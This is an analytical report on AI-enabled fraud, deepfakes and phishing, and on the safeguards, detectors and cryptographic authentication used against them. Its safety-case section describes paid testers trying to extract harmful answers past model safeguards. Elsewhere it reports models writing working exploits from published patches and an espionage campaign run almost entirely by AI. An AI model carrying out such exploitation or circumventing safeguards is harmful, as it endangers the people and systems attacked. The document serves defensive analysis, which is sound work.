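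The cybersecurity estimates come from different tests, so the later one doesn't mean the gap has widened. AISI compared the open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, with older closed models. On 70 short tasks, it performed like models from four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI thought would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model from almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, also judged GLM-5.2 to be well behind the strongest closed American models in cybersecurity.

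A delay of a few months helps somewhat against hackers, because defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix flaws before attackers have similar tools without safeguards. But the fixes can also help attackers. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes that the developers had published but not yet sent to users into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

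The delay matters much less for fraud and propaganda, because an attacker doesn't need the newest model. Iofinova and colleagues describe small models that imitate one person's emails after training on about 75 examples. In a human study they cite, evaluators rated more than half of the imitations genuine, even though the researchers had primed them to be suspicious. Open-weight models could write a convincing note from a supplier well before 2026, so the Corran fraudster could use a model downloaded last year even if every commercial model began refusing to write such notes.

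Some developers try to build safety into the weights before they release them. Moonshot deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attacks on software, according to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). Bengio and colleagues warn that people with the technical skill can often restore abilities a developer has removed. They see more promise in leaving harmful material out of the training data, though developers can't be sure of finding all of it in such large datasets. Other developers build in little safety. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it in offensive hacking and in biology with possible military uses, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

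### Estimating the effort that safeguards add

The main argument for safeguards is that they cost attackers time, and some attackers will give up. Clymer and colleagues propose a way to measure this as part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is below a stated level. They consider novices who have little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and who would have to work for more than two weeks to cause large-scale harm. The developer would estimate the added effort in four stages:

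1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that covers the likely ways of causing the harm.
2. Paid testers try to get useful answers to these requests, and the developer records how many each tester obtains and how long it takes.
3. The developer adds time for every ban a tester would have received. It doesn't actually ban the testers, since that would leave them less time to look for weaknesses. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks.
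4. The developer combines the results into a curve showing how much time the safeguards add for any number of requests.

Let *r* be the number of requests a novice has made, *Q* the number he makes per day, and *E(r)* the time he has spent getting past safeguards. His chance of success depends on the help he has received, so safeguards delay it:

p_with(r/Q + E(r)) = p_without(r/Q)

Here *p_without(t)* is the attacker's chance of success after *t* days with an unprotected model, and *p_with(t)* is his chance with a safeguarded one. The expected harm per year is the number of attempts times the damage from each success times the average chance of success, given how long people are willing to keep trying.

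Suppose that 100 novices try each year, and that each has a 20 percent chance of success after 300 requests. At ten requests a day, this takes 30 days with an unprotected model. If 40 of them persist that long, eight succeed. If safeguards add 60 days and only five persist for the full 90, one succeeds.

The developer then subtracts the harm that novices would cause if its model didn't exist. This makes sense for deciding whether to release one more model. But as open-weight models improve, more novices could succeed without the developer's model, so the harm attributable to that model falls even while total harm rises.

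Clymer and colleagues also simulated what would happen if someone suddenly found a technique that defeated all the safeguards. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, so a developer that responds within one month would have enough time to act. They call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. The estimate also depends on testers being at least as capable as the novices they stand in for.

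By their own account, the method is hard to apply where a few requests can do serious harm. The Corran fraud is such a case, since the criminal needs only an email and perhaps a phone script. An extra hour of work won't deter him from trying to steal $84,000. A mass scammer could spread the same hour over 10,000 messages, adding almost no work to each. Downstream defenses change other terms in the same equation. They reduce the chance that an attack succeeds or the damage if it does, whichever model the attacker used.

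### What developers have caught

Using commercial models also leaves records. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that finding misuse afterwards was technically far easier than preventing it, because an investigator can compare hundreds of requests from one account with an attack that has already happened. They also thought that the risk of suspension or prosecution might deter some people.

Developers' threat reports from 2025 and 2026 describe misuse of their AI models, including accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse and scams and political campaigns that OpenAI traced to ChatGPT users. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the consultancy Booz Allen, recounts a large espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in autumn 2025, which AI had conducted almost entirely by itself.

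A safeguard can be useful even when it fails to prevent an attack. The refusal didn't stop the campaign against Takaichi, but OpenAI learned from the user's later requests how large the operation was, which would have been hard to establish from social media posts alone. If the user had edited the status reports with one of the operation's own open-weight models, OpenAI would have seen none of them.

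AI companies' misuse reports can't show how much misuse the companies miss. In early 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor complained that nobody had reliable evidence of how well monitoring worked, because developers disclosed so little. Later reports describe many more cases, but a company can list only the accounts it found, and it chooses which cases to publish. A ban also doesn't show whether the user opened another account or moved to another service. Careless users are probably overrepresented in these reports.

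This kind of monitoring largely misses attackers who run their own models. In August 2026 researchers at the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios. If the attackers ran the models on their own machines, no developer had an account to close or a record to search. Narayanan and Kapoor proposed requiring everyone who hosts an open or closed model for others to monitor and report misuse. This would cover people who rent access to an open-weight model but not those who run one at home. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

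Safeguards probably do most to stop people with little skill and patience who won't look for another model after a refusal. Nobody has a good count of these people, because when someone gives up there is no crime to investigate.

### Content that is harmful in itself

Missing context is not a problem when no purpose could make the content acceptable. Narayanan and Kapoor's clearest example is child sexual abuse imagery. A model can refuse every such request without information about who is asking or why, and without harming honest users.

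Sexual images of adults are harder to handle, because the model can't know whether the person shown has consented. Narayanan and Kapoor listed images made without consent as another exception, then corrected the essay after a reader raised this point. Many developers don't let their models generate any nude images, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider a reasonable trade-off. Some legitimate users lose out, but far fewer than if a model refused to write emails.

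Open-weight models limit the protection even here. Modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to Bengio and colleagues. One would expect this if commercial refusals work and offenders go elsewhere, so it is no reason for commercial developers to drop them. But much of the remaining protection depends on the people who train and distribute open-weight image models, who can keep abusive and sexual material out of the training data.

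## Detecting fakes by software and by eye

An attacker who gets past a model's safeguards, or uses a model without any, still has to send his fake to someone who might recognize it as fake. Software can search a recording for traces left by a generator. Corran's clerk can listen for an odd pause in the sales manager's voice, and a bank can compare a customer's selfie with his passport photo. All of these methods need some difference between the fake and the real thing, and developers improve generators largely by removing such differences.

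Attackers can also test their fakes against a detector before publishing them. The Westhaven team could make ten fake recordings of the mayor, run them through a commercially available detector, and publish the one that scores as most genuine. The detector's developer usually gets examples from a new generator only after people have begun to use that generator.

Some forms of detection can still work when others fail, though. Software may find traces that no listener would notice, and developers can retrain it on newer fakes. Several groups have measured how much accuracy a detector loses before retraining.

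### Software detectors on new material

A detector gives each file a score, and the user picks a threshold above which a file counts as fake. Researchers often report the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine file. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested open-source detectors on 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that users of social media and of TrueMedia.org, a free checking service, had flagged as possibly fake in 2024. The detectors had AUCs close to 1 on academic test sets; an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. On the flagged material, the paper reports that AUC fell by an average of 50 percent for video, 48 percent for audio and 45 percent for images, though the three video detectors it lists fell by about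 41 percent.

Commercial detectors did better, and the best ones correctly classified 78 percent of the videos, 82 percent of the images and 89 percent of the audio. None reached 90 percent, which Chandra and colleagues considered a low estimate of trained analysts' accuracy. The files were probably harder to classify than average, because users tended to submit ones they couldn't judge themselves. The audio figure may be too high, since the analysts sometimes consulted commercial detectors when deciding which recordings were fake.

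Retraining recovered part of the loss. After training on 60 percent of the collection, the best open-source detectors correctly classified 75 percent of the remaining videos and 86 percent of the remaining audio, close to the accuracy of the commercial products. Accuracy on images barely improved. Even the retrained detectors missed a much larger share of fake recordings that had background music, which forgers often add.

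Newer generators have reopened the gap. For *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) used seven video generators released between July 2025 and March 2026 to make 2,420 silent five-second clips of people speaking in public, and mixed them with 271 real clips. They tested nine detectors, all trained on a 2019 collection of manipulated faces. The table gives some results from both studies.

| Detector | Medium | AUC on the earlier test | AUC on newer material | Source |
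|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenConViT | Video | 0.96 | 0.63 | Chandra and colleagues |
| AASIST | Audio | 1.00 | 0.43 | Chandra and colleagues |
| NPR | Images | 0.98 | 0.53 | Chandra and colleagues |
| DFD-FCG | Video | 0.94 | 0.50 | Shykula and colleagues |
| GenD-PE | Video | 0.90 | 0.70 | Shykula and colleagues |

GenD-PE was the best of the nine detectors. DFD-FCG scored 0.57 on clips from open-source generators and only 0.35 on clips from commercial ones, so it tended to rate the commercial fakes as more genuine than the real videos. The test is harsh because a vendor would not normally sell a detector trained only on 2019 face swaps, but it shows how a detector performs when nobody updates it.

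Voice detectors have the same weakness. *VoxENES 2026* (Sharma and Wang, 2026) tested eight detectors, without retraining them, on English and Spanish speech generated by ten recent systems. The best detector had an equal error rate of 29 percent, meaning that when its threshold was set to make both kinds of error equally common, it missed 29 percent of fakes and flagged 29 percent of genuine speech. Most of the others did no better than guessing.

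Vendors report much better figures. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), a paper about one company's product, cites a leaderboard post according to which 13 audio systems scored above 95 percent. That is plausible for products whose developers retrain them often, so the academic results can't represent the whole market. But a leaderboard score can't show how well a product will detect fakes from a voice generator released next month.

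A detector's accuracy score can mislead a buyer even when it is measured correctly. For *VendorBench-100*, Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues (2026) ran 36 detectors on 100 deliberately difficult images. Because 79 were fake, a program that called every image fake would have been 79 percent accurate. Commercial services had the best typical performance, but some detectors that were good at ranking fakes above genuine images did poorly at the threshold their makers had set. Buyers should therefore find out what share of genuine files a detector flags at the threshold they will use.

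### Rare fakes and false alarms

The share of genuine items that a detector wrongly flags matters most where fakes are rare. Suppose a bank runs a detector on every incoming call, one call in 10,000 is fake, and the detector is right 95 percent of the time on both fake and genuine calls. In a million calls, it catches 95 of the 100 fakes and wrongly flags 49,995 of the 999,900 genuine calls, which is about 526 false alarms for each fake caught. If the bank's staff spend two minutes on every flagged call, they work about 17.5 hours for each fake caught.

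The general formula is:

False alarms per fake caught = ((1 − b) / b) × (f / d)

Here *b* is the share of calls that are fake, *f* is the share of genuine calls that the detector flags, and *d* is the share of fakes that it catches. The table compares the 95 percent detector with one that is 71 percent accurate on both fake and genuine calls, like the best detector in Sharma and Wang's test.

| Share of calls that are fake | False alarms per fake, 95% accurate | False alarms per fake, 71% accurate |
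|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 526 | 4,080 |
| 1 in 100 | 5.2 | 40 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.5 | 3.7 |

The bank can raise the threshold to get fewer false alarms, but then it misses more fakes. To catch 95 percent of fakes with one false alarm per fake caught, it would need a detector that flags only about one genuine call in 10,500. It would do better to run the detector only on calls it has reason to suspect, such as a request from a new phone to move most of the balance. If one in ten of those calls is fake, the 95 percent detector catches two fakes for each false alarm.

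### People judging by eye and ear

People don't detect fakes reliably either. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants and found an average accuracy of 55.5 percent, not significantly better than guessing.

| Medium | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Audio | 62.1% |
| Video | 57.3% |
| Images | 53.2% |
| Text | 52.0% |

Training people, giving them AI tools or showing them exaggerated versions of the fakes raised accuracy to about 65 percent. *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, by Somoray, Miller and Holmes, reviewed attempts to make people better at detecting deepfakes and found mixed results. Participants in such studies also know that some of the material may be fake, whereas Corran's clerk has no such warning when answering the phone.

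Some people do much better in some conditions. *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026) compared 200 people with 95 detectors. On phone videos of people doing ordinary things at home, the people were right 78 percent of the time and the detectors 54 percent. On videos from YouTube, the figures were 74 and 61 percent.

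Much of the disagreement probably comes from the kind of fake tested. Postiglione and colleagues used publicly available tools that swap one face for another in a home video, and such tools can leave visible errors. Shykula and colleagues used generators that produce the whole scene, and their viewers recognized only 52.6 percent of the fakes. Viewers in the same study recognized 74.5 and 69.8 percent of the fakes in two other recent collections. If this explanation is right, people will keep their advantage over software only until the better generators become standard.

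People can also maintain their detection rate for fakes by trusting recordings less. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) compares listeners with an earlier group from 2021. The newer group recognized 71.2 percent of fake recordings, close to the earlier group's 72.9 percent, but accepted only 64.1 percent of genuine ones, down from 72.7 percent. Such distrust would hurt the mayor of Westhaven, who needs voters to believe a real recording in which he denies the hospital story.

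### Phishing emails and staff training

Phishing studies can measure what people do as well as what they notice. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, sent test emails to 101 people, mostly recruited around universities, who had agreed to receive targeted marketing emails. They split the participants into four groups of about 25 and counted how many clicked the link.

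| Email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, lightly adapted | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI, with human corrections | 56% |

The AI tool searched the web for each person, then wrote a profile and an email tailored to it. The profiles were accurate and useful in 88 percent of cases. Each email cost about four cents, and doing the same work by hand took about 34 minutes.

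The experiment supports the claim that AI can match a competent human phisher at a tiny fraction of the cost. It doesn't show that AI makes phishing four or five times as effective, because the human experts beat the spam by just as much. The groups were also small, with about 25 people each, so a click rate of 54 percent is compatible with a true rate from roughly 35 to 75 percent. The review *SoK* cites the same two click rates, probably from this experiment, so they shouldn't count as separate evidence.

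Later work has not settled the matter. Because sending attacks to real targets raised ethical concerns, *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* instead compares how suspicious people found AI-written emails and real phishing emails. These ratings can't confirm a click rate.

Employers mostly respond to phishing with training, and the best evidence on such training comes from UC San Diego Health. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) followed more than 19,500 employees there through eight months of simulated phishing in 2023. The hospital system randomly assigned each employee to one of four kinds of training or to a control group. Anyone in a training group who clicked a link saw advice on spotting phishing, while people in the control group saw only an error page.

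Trained employees clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The hospital system also required a yearly security course, and people who had just finished it clicked as often as people who had taken it long before. The training may have helped so little partly because few employees paid attention to the advice. They completed only 24 percent of the training sessions, and more than half of the sessions lasted less than ten seconds. Those who finished an interactive exercise were 19 percent less likely to click later, but they may already have been more careful.

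The wording of the email mattered far more than the training. A fake notice about an Outlook password fooled 1.8 percent of recipients, and one about vacation policy fooled 30.8 percent. That 29-point difference is 17 times the effect of training. Over the eight months, 56 percent of employees clicked at least once. The trial didn't compare AI-written emails with others, but an attacker with a model can easily try many stories and keep the ones that work. Training could still be useful if it teaches people to report suspicious messages quickly, which the trial didn't measure.

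AI can also screen employees' incoming emails for phishing. Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, to rate how suspicious each of 381 emails was. It recognized 97 percent of the 363 phishing emails and flagged none of the 18 legitimate ones. Eighteen is too few to show that false alarms are rare, because a filter that wrongly flagged one legitimate email in ten would still have about a 15 percent chance of flagging none of the 18.

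Such a filter can judge what an email asks for as well as how it reads. It could flag every request to change a supplier's bank details, however well written, but someone at Corran would still have to check whether each one was genuine.

### Voices, selfies and identity documents

Banks and other firms also identify customers by how they look or sound. Voice recognition software turns a customer's speech into a numerical template and compares later callers' voices with it. A good enough voice clone should match the template too, and the bank would accept it unless it had another way to spot the fake.

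British banks still find the software useful. *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the industry's trade body, UK Finance, puts losses from telephone banking fraud at £7.9 million in 2025, down 53 percent in a year and the lowest on record. UK Finance calls voice recognition effective at preventing this fraud, but adds that fewer customers now bank by phone. Internet banking losses fell 32 percent in the same year without voice checks, so part of the telephone decline probably has other causes.

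The figures show that cheap voice cloning has not yet led to a wave of successful attacks on telephone banking. Most impostors who call a bank may not have a recording of the customer to clone, or may find it easier to trick the customer into paying. Voice recognition stops impostors who don't use a clone, but a bank that relies on it alone would have little protection if more of them started using one.

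Selfie checks have a similar weakness. A customer opening an account photographs an identity document, then takes a picture or short video of their face, and software compares the two and looks for signs that the person is really there. In a "selfie injection", the attacker feeds the software a prepared file in place of the camera's picture. BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, which partnered with UK Finance on the report and sell fraud prevention to banks, warn that criminals use this trick to bypass identity checks, but give no figures.

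A bank can defend against fake faces by judging whether the face looks real or by checking that the picture came from the phone's camera. Better fakes defeat the first defense but don't help an attacker get past the camera check, though he could still break the software or point a real camera at a screen. A passkey avoids the problem because it doesn't require judging anyone's appearance.

Identity documents have proved harder for AI to fake than faces. In *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, Vinogradov (2026) used publicly available image generators, including Stable Diffusion, Flux and Nano Banana, to create documents from scratch, place an existing template in a realistic scene, swap portraits and insert text. The results looked plausible at a glance but failed closer inspection. The generators smoothed away fine security patterns, garbled tiny lettering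 and couldn't reproduce the texture of an engraved portrait, and several put bears on California driver's licenses.

This is one specialist's assessment of selected examples, with no measured error rate, and it covers ready-made tools without special training. It is still good evidence that an expert with a sharp image could catch most such forgeries in early 2026. Many firms don't check that closely. Vinogradov notes that a blurred or badly lit photograph hides the details an examiner needs, and *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites a test in which simple changes to image quality defeated most open-source detectors.

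Criminals may not need AI for this step. Vinogradov examined two underground services, OnlyFake and VerifTools, and concluded that they mostly use ordinary editing software to paste new names and portraits into templates of real documents. News reports describe OnlyFake documents passing checks at cryptocurrency exchanges and payment firms. Those firms could ask for a sharp video of the customer tilting the document, so that an examiner can see whether the hologram changes as it should. That would stop today's forgeries, but video generators may become able to fake such a video. Checking the document number and name against the issuer's records would keep working, because a more realistic forgery doesn't change those records.

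### Where detection still helps

Detection is more useful when people treat its result as a reason to look further. A newsroom with 500 clips from a protest can't investigate all of them, but it can start with the ones that a detector flags or that its staff disagree about. Postiglione and colleagues found that people tended to accept fakes while detectors tended to reject genuine videos. They averaged the judgments of about six people per video and combined that average with the detectors' results. The combination was right about 94 percent of the time on the YouTube videos and 92 percent on the home videos, and it was never confidently wrong. On the home videos, the averaged human judgments were just as accurate without the software, which only removed the last 1 percent of confident errors.

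Forensic analysts have more time and can use evidence from outside the file. When Chandra and colleagues sorted their collection, they searched for the original of each picture or video, compared it with the flagged copy, consulted fact-checkers' reports and looked for signs of AI, such as lips out of step with the voice. Rechecks of a sample led to a different label in 7 to 9 percent of cases, and one of the two labels was almost always "unknown". If the Westhaven recording is a real speech with one sentence altered, finding the original would expose the change however good the cloned voice is. The search may take days, which is a long time three weeks before an election, but the result can still support a platform's decision to remove the accounts or a later prosecution.

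Investigators can also ignore the quality of the content and examine the accounts behind it. OpenAI exposed "Dr Manuel Godsin" through his credentials and photograph, not his prose. Accounts that share a phone number, post the same links within minutes of one another or send money to the same mule can reveal a network even if every message is flawless. UK Finance reports that when it shared the industry's intelligence with a major platform, the platform detected 30 percent more fraudulent advertisements. Its members also disrupted 12,438 money mules in 2025.

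Operators can hide these patterns too, by using AI agents to vary when accounts post and give each one its own history. But they must then pay for a separate phone number, device and payment account for each account.

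## Authentication with cryptographic keys and registered senders

A bank that can't rely on a customer's face or voice can use a cryptographic key at login to verify the customer's device. Similar cryptographic signatures can show who placed a call or published a photograph.

### How a passkey works

A passkey is a pair of long numbers: a private key that produces signatures and a public key that anyone can use to check them. The method is secure only if nobody can work out the private key from the public one. A security key is a small device, often plugged into a USB port, that stores private keys and signs with them. Both follow FIDO2, a set of login standards backed by an industry group, the FIDO Alliance.

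Suppose the Corran fraudster wants to read the email of Brandt's sales manager, to learn when invoices fall due. When the manager set up a passkey, her phone created the two keys and sent the public one to her email provider. It stored the private one under the provider's web address. Each login then takes five steps:

1. The provider's website sends her browser a challenge, which is a random number that the site will accept only once.
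2. The browser gives the phone the challenge and the address of the page that sent it.
3. The phone looks for a key stored under that address, and the manager unlocks it with a fingerprint, her face or a PIN.
4. The phone signs the challenge and the address together.
5. The website checks the signature with the public key, and checks that the challenge and the address are its own.

The fraudster can build a flawless copy of the login page at an address one letter different from the real one. The phone's software checks the address and finds no key for it, so the login stops at step 3 even if the manager believes the page is real. He could fetch a real challenge from the provider and pass it to her, but any signature would cover the fake address, and the provider would reject it. He can't talk her into reading out the private key either, because the phone never shows it to her.

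Many passkeys sync between a person's devices through a company such as Apple or Google. This makes a lost phone less of a problem, but someone who takes over the syncing account may get the keys too. Other passkeys are device-bound, meaning they never leave one piece of hardware. According to the FIDO Alliance, the US standards agency NIST accepts synced passkeys for the second of its three levels of login security and device-bound ones for the third and highest.

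### One-time passcodes

A one-time passcode is a short number that a bank sends to a customer's phone or that an app generates. It shows that someone has the phone, but it isn't tied to a web address. A criminal who impersonates the bank convincingly can therefore get the customer to type the code into a fake page or read it out over the phone, and then has a few minutes to enter it on the real site.

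The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) describes scammers posing as courier companies that need a small fee to redeliver a parcel. Victims entered their card details on a fake site, and some also gave a passcode, which the criminals used to add the card to Google Pay or Apple Pay.

British criminals do the same, and UK Finance nevertheless credits passcodes and similar checks with lowering the average loss. Its figures for remote-purchase fraud, in which a criminal uses stolen card details to buy something online, by phone or by post, give this picture:

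| Year | Cases | Total losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1.44 million | £432.3 million | £300 |
| 2021 | 2.43 million | £412.5 million | £170 |
| 2023 | 2.13 million | £360.5 million | £169 |
| 2025 | 3.20 million | £423.5 million | £132 |

Criminals took less from each card but used more than twice as many cards, so total losses were only 2 percent lower in 2025 than in 2016. Card spending grew in the meantime, and fraud of all kinds on British cards fell from 8.4p to 5.7p per £100 spent.

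It is hard to say how much the passcodes contributed to the fall in the average, because most of it came before March 2022, when Britain's financial regulator began fully enforcing extra checks on online card payments. Many banks had introduced the checks earlier, though. The passcodes probably limited how much a criminal could take from one card, but they didn't stop criminals from getting codes, and the number of cases in 2025 was the highest on record.

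### Comparing login methods

In 2019, Google and researchers at New York University and the University of California, San Diego published a year-long study of how often an extra check at login stopped attempts to hijack Google accounts.

| Extra check | Automated attacks stopped | Mass phishing stopped | Targeted attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code sent by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% |
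| Prompt on the user's phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Security key | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The study is old, and people who used security keys in 2019 were probably more careful than average. The last two columns are still useful because AI lets criminals tailor attacks to everyone, as they once did for only a few targets. Text-message codes let through 4 percent of mass phishing and 24 percent of targeted attacks. If mass phishing comes to resemble targeted attacks, the codes could fail up to six times as often, while the result for security keys would not change.

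In the summer of 2022, criminals texted employees of two American technology companies, Twilio and Cloudflare, links to fake login pages. Some Twilio employees entered their details, and the attackers reached customer data. Three Cloudflare employees entered their passwords, and the fake page would have asked for a passcode next. But Cloudflare required a security key for every login, and the attackers didn't get in. A comparison of two companies isn't a controlled experiment, though the attacks were so alike that the same group may have been behind both.

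Passkeys have spread widely since then. The head of the FIDO Alliance estimated that people use more than 4 billion of them, according to Biometric Update's *FIDO’s Andrew Shikiar predicts the triumph of wallets in 2026*. Singapore added passkeys to Singpass, its national login system, on July 1, 2026. That month, OpenAI made hardware-backed passkeys compulsory for members of Trusted Access for Cyber, its program for vetted security users, according to Chong (2026), *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members*, published on the site of Yubico, which sells such hardware.

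Passkey logins have doubled but adoption remains slow, according to data from the password manager Dashlane (Muncaster, 2026, *Passkey Authentications Double but Adoption Still Slow*). *Gains in passkey adoption as primary authentication option lag behind availability* (McConvey, 2026) adds that passkeys are still a secondary way to log in. These figures count keys and logins, so they don't measure how much fraud passkeys have prevented.

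Slow adoption weakens passkeys even for people who have them. If the email provider also accepts a password and a texted code, an attacker can use a fake page to claim that passkeys are temporarily unavailable and ask for the code, which leaves the account only as safe as the code. Users get full protection only when the site lets them turn off the alternative.

### Getting around the key

Every service needs a way to let people back in when they lose their phones. In one experiment in the same Google study, 38 percent of users didn't have their phone with them when asked to use it. An attacker can pose as a user who has lost a phone. In August 2023 Okta, which provides login software to other companies, warned that callers had persuaded several customers' help desks to reset all the login checks on powerful accounts. A cloned voice makes such a call easier. After the reset, the attacker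 can register his own passkey, and the system will treat him as the rightful owner. The FIDO Alliance links to a Security Boulevard article headlined "Attackers Can't Steal Passkeys, So They're Enrolling Their Own".

Some attackers use the genuine login page. Televisions and other devices without a keyboard often show a short code and ask the user to enter it on a website from a phone. A criminal can start such a login on his own computer and send the code to a sales manager in a fake meeting invitation. When she enters it, her passkey works because the website is genuine, and the provider logs in the criminal's computer. A company that doesn't need this kind of login can switch it off.

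A criminal can also steal access after the manager logs in. Websites give the browser a token, called a session cookie, so that people don't have to log in again for every page. Malicious software on the manager's computer can copy the cookie, and the criminal can then use it from elsewhere without a passkey. Websites can limit the damage by making sessions expire quickly or by tying each one to a second key that stays in the computer's hardware.

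Software that controls the whole device can, for example, change a payment after the customer has logged in. The bank can detect this by having a separate device display the recipient and amount and sign both. An altered payment would then fail the signature check.

These measures don't stop a deceived customer from making a payment. In the first half of 2026, victims sent the money themselves in 80.8 percent of the scams reported in Singapore, and in most cases the scammer never controlled the account. A passkey can keep the Corran fraudster out of Brandt's mailbox, where he could find the invoice dates, but a deceived clerk at Corran would still log in to the bank with her own passkey and send him the $84,000.

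### Registered text senders

For a long time, anyone sending a text message could type any name as the sender. Phones group messages by sender name, so a criminal who typed a bank's name could make a fake message appear directly below the bank's real ones. In December 2021 and January 2022, scammers did this to customers of the Singaporean bank OCBC, and about 790 people lost a total of S$13.7 million.

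Singapore opened a registry of sender names in March 2022 and made it compulsory in January 2023. An organization that wants its name on its messages must register it, and phone companies relabel messages from unregistered names as likely scams. The quality of the message doesn't matter, because phone companies check only whether the name is registered.

Singapore's telecoms regulator reported that text message scams fell 64 percent between the last quarter of 2021 and the second quarter of 2022. This drop probably overstates the registry's effect. The starting quarter included part of the OCBC attack, so cases would have fallen anyway, and banks stopped putting links in their messages around the same time. Registration was still voluntary when the regulator made the comparison.

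The registry covers only ordinary text messages. The Singapore Police Force reports that the fake courier messages arrive through Apple's iMessage, from random email addresses or foreign numbers. iMessage looks much like text messaging to users, but its messages don't pass through the registry. This is a case of displacement, and closing the gap would require a registry for each service.

Email authentication has a similar limit. Brandt can publish records that let other mail systems reject messages with a forged Brandt address. The Corran fraudster owns the address that differs by one letter, so his message passes the same check.

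### Authenticated phone calls

Criminals can also make a phone display a number that isn't theirs. To prevent this, large American phone companies have had to sign calls since June 2021. The caller's company attaches a signed statement at one of three levels. At the highest, it confirms that it knows the customer and that the customer may use the number. At the second, it confirms only that it knows the customer, and at the lowest, only that it passed on a call from elsewhere. The recipient's company checks the signature and can warn its customer or block the call.

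A signed call proves very little about the caller's honesty. A criminal who rents a number in his own name, or in a stolen one, can get the highest attestation level. If the fake sales manager calls Corran from a new mobile number and says he has changed phones, the signature will be valid. Older parts of the phone network also drop the signature.

When one of Singapore's large banks calls a customer, its app shows a notification as the call begins. An impostor can't make the notification appear, however well he imitates the bank's staff. But he can still succeed if the customer doesn't know to look for it or believes him when he says the app is down. A missing notification is a reliable warning only if the bank sends one with every call and customers know that it does. The Singapore police also planned a 2026 test of a single number prefix for their calls to the public, which would likewise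 depend on people knowing about it.

### Digital identity wallets

A digital identity wallet is an app that holds signed versions of documents such as a driver's license. To confirm a new customer's age, a bank sends a request to the wallet, which shows the customer what information the bank wants. If the customer agrees, the wallet sends the license agency's signed statement and signs a challenge with a key on the phone, which shows that the statement wasn't copied from another device. Some wallets can confirm that a person is over 18 without revealing a birth date.

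A digital credential signed by the issuing agency removes the examiner's problem with blurred pictures of documents. A better image generator doesn't help to forge the agency's signature. The European Union requires its member states to offer digital identity wallets by the end of 2026, and the FIDO Alliance has begun work on certifying them, according to Biometric Update's *FIDO Alliance broadens scope with new digital credentials work deployments* (2025).

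A wallet is only as reliable as the check the agency made before issuing the document. If an impostor gets a license in another person's name with forged papers, every later signature will confirm the false identity. A person can also open an account with their own wallet and then hand the account to a criminal, as some money mules do. Wallets may also create a new scam, in which a fake employer asks applicants to share their identity. The wallet can show who is asking, but the applicant still has to decide whether the employer is real.

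### Signed photographs and recordings

C2PA, the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, applies signatures to media. A camera or editing program attaches a record of the file's origin and history, along with a digital fingerprint of its contents, and signs both together. If someone later changes the contents, the fingerprint no longer matches. An editing program that supports the standard can add its own signed entry, so a viewer can trace the file back to the camera.

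A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key signed this file with these claims, but not that the claims are true. A photographer can get a fake image signed by displaying it on a good screen and photographing it with a signing camera. In 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates for one of its cameras after a photographer used its multiple-exposure mode to make it sign a picture it hadn't taken.

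An unsigned file proves even less, because most genuine files are unsigned too. Many cameras don't support the standard, some platforms strip the record when people upload a file, and a screenshot leaves it behind. A witness to police violence may also remove it for safety. If *g* is the share of genuine recordings that carry a signature, and forgers never have one, then:

Odds of a fake, given no signature = odds of a fake beforehand × 1 / (1 − g)

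A missing signature is useful evidence that a clip is fake only when nearly everyone signs their genuine clips. Suppose a newsroom thinks that one clip in five is fake. If 2 percent of genuine clips carry signatures, a missing signature raises the chance of a fake from 20 percent to 20.3 percent. If 95 percent carry them, it raises the chance to 83 percent.

A single publisher can reach that point much sooner. If Westhaven's council signs every official video, and local reporters know it, they will immediately suspect an unsigned "official" video. The fake recording of the mayor avoids this suspicion because it is presented as a secret recording from a private meeting, which nobody would expect to be signed. Signing still helps the mayor afterwards, because voters who distrust every recording can check that the denial came from the council. Software detectors and trained listeners can't establish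 that.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

Passkeys, signed calls, wallets and signed media depend on the assumption that nobody can work out a private key from a public one. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that this assumption may no longer hold for all the cryptography in use. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies informed the US government, restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods.

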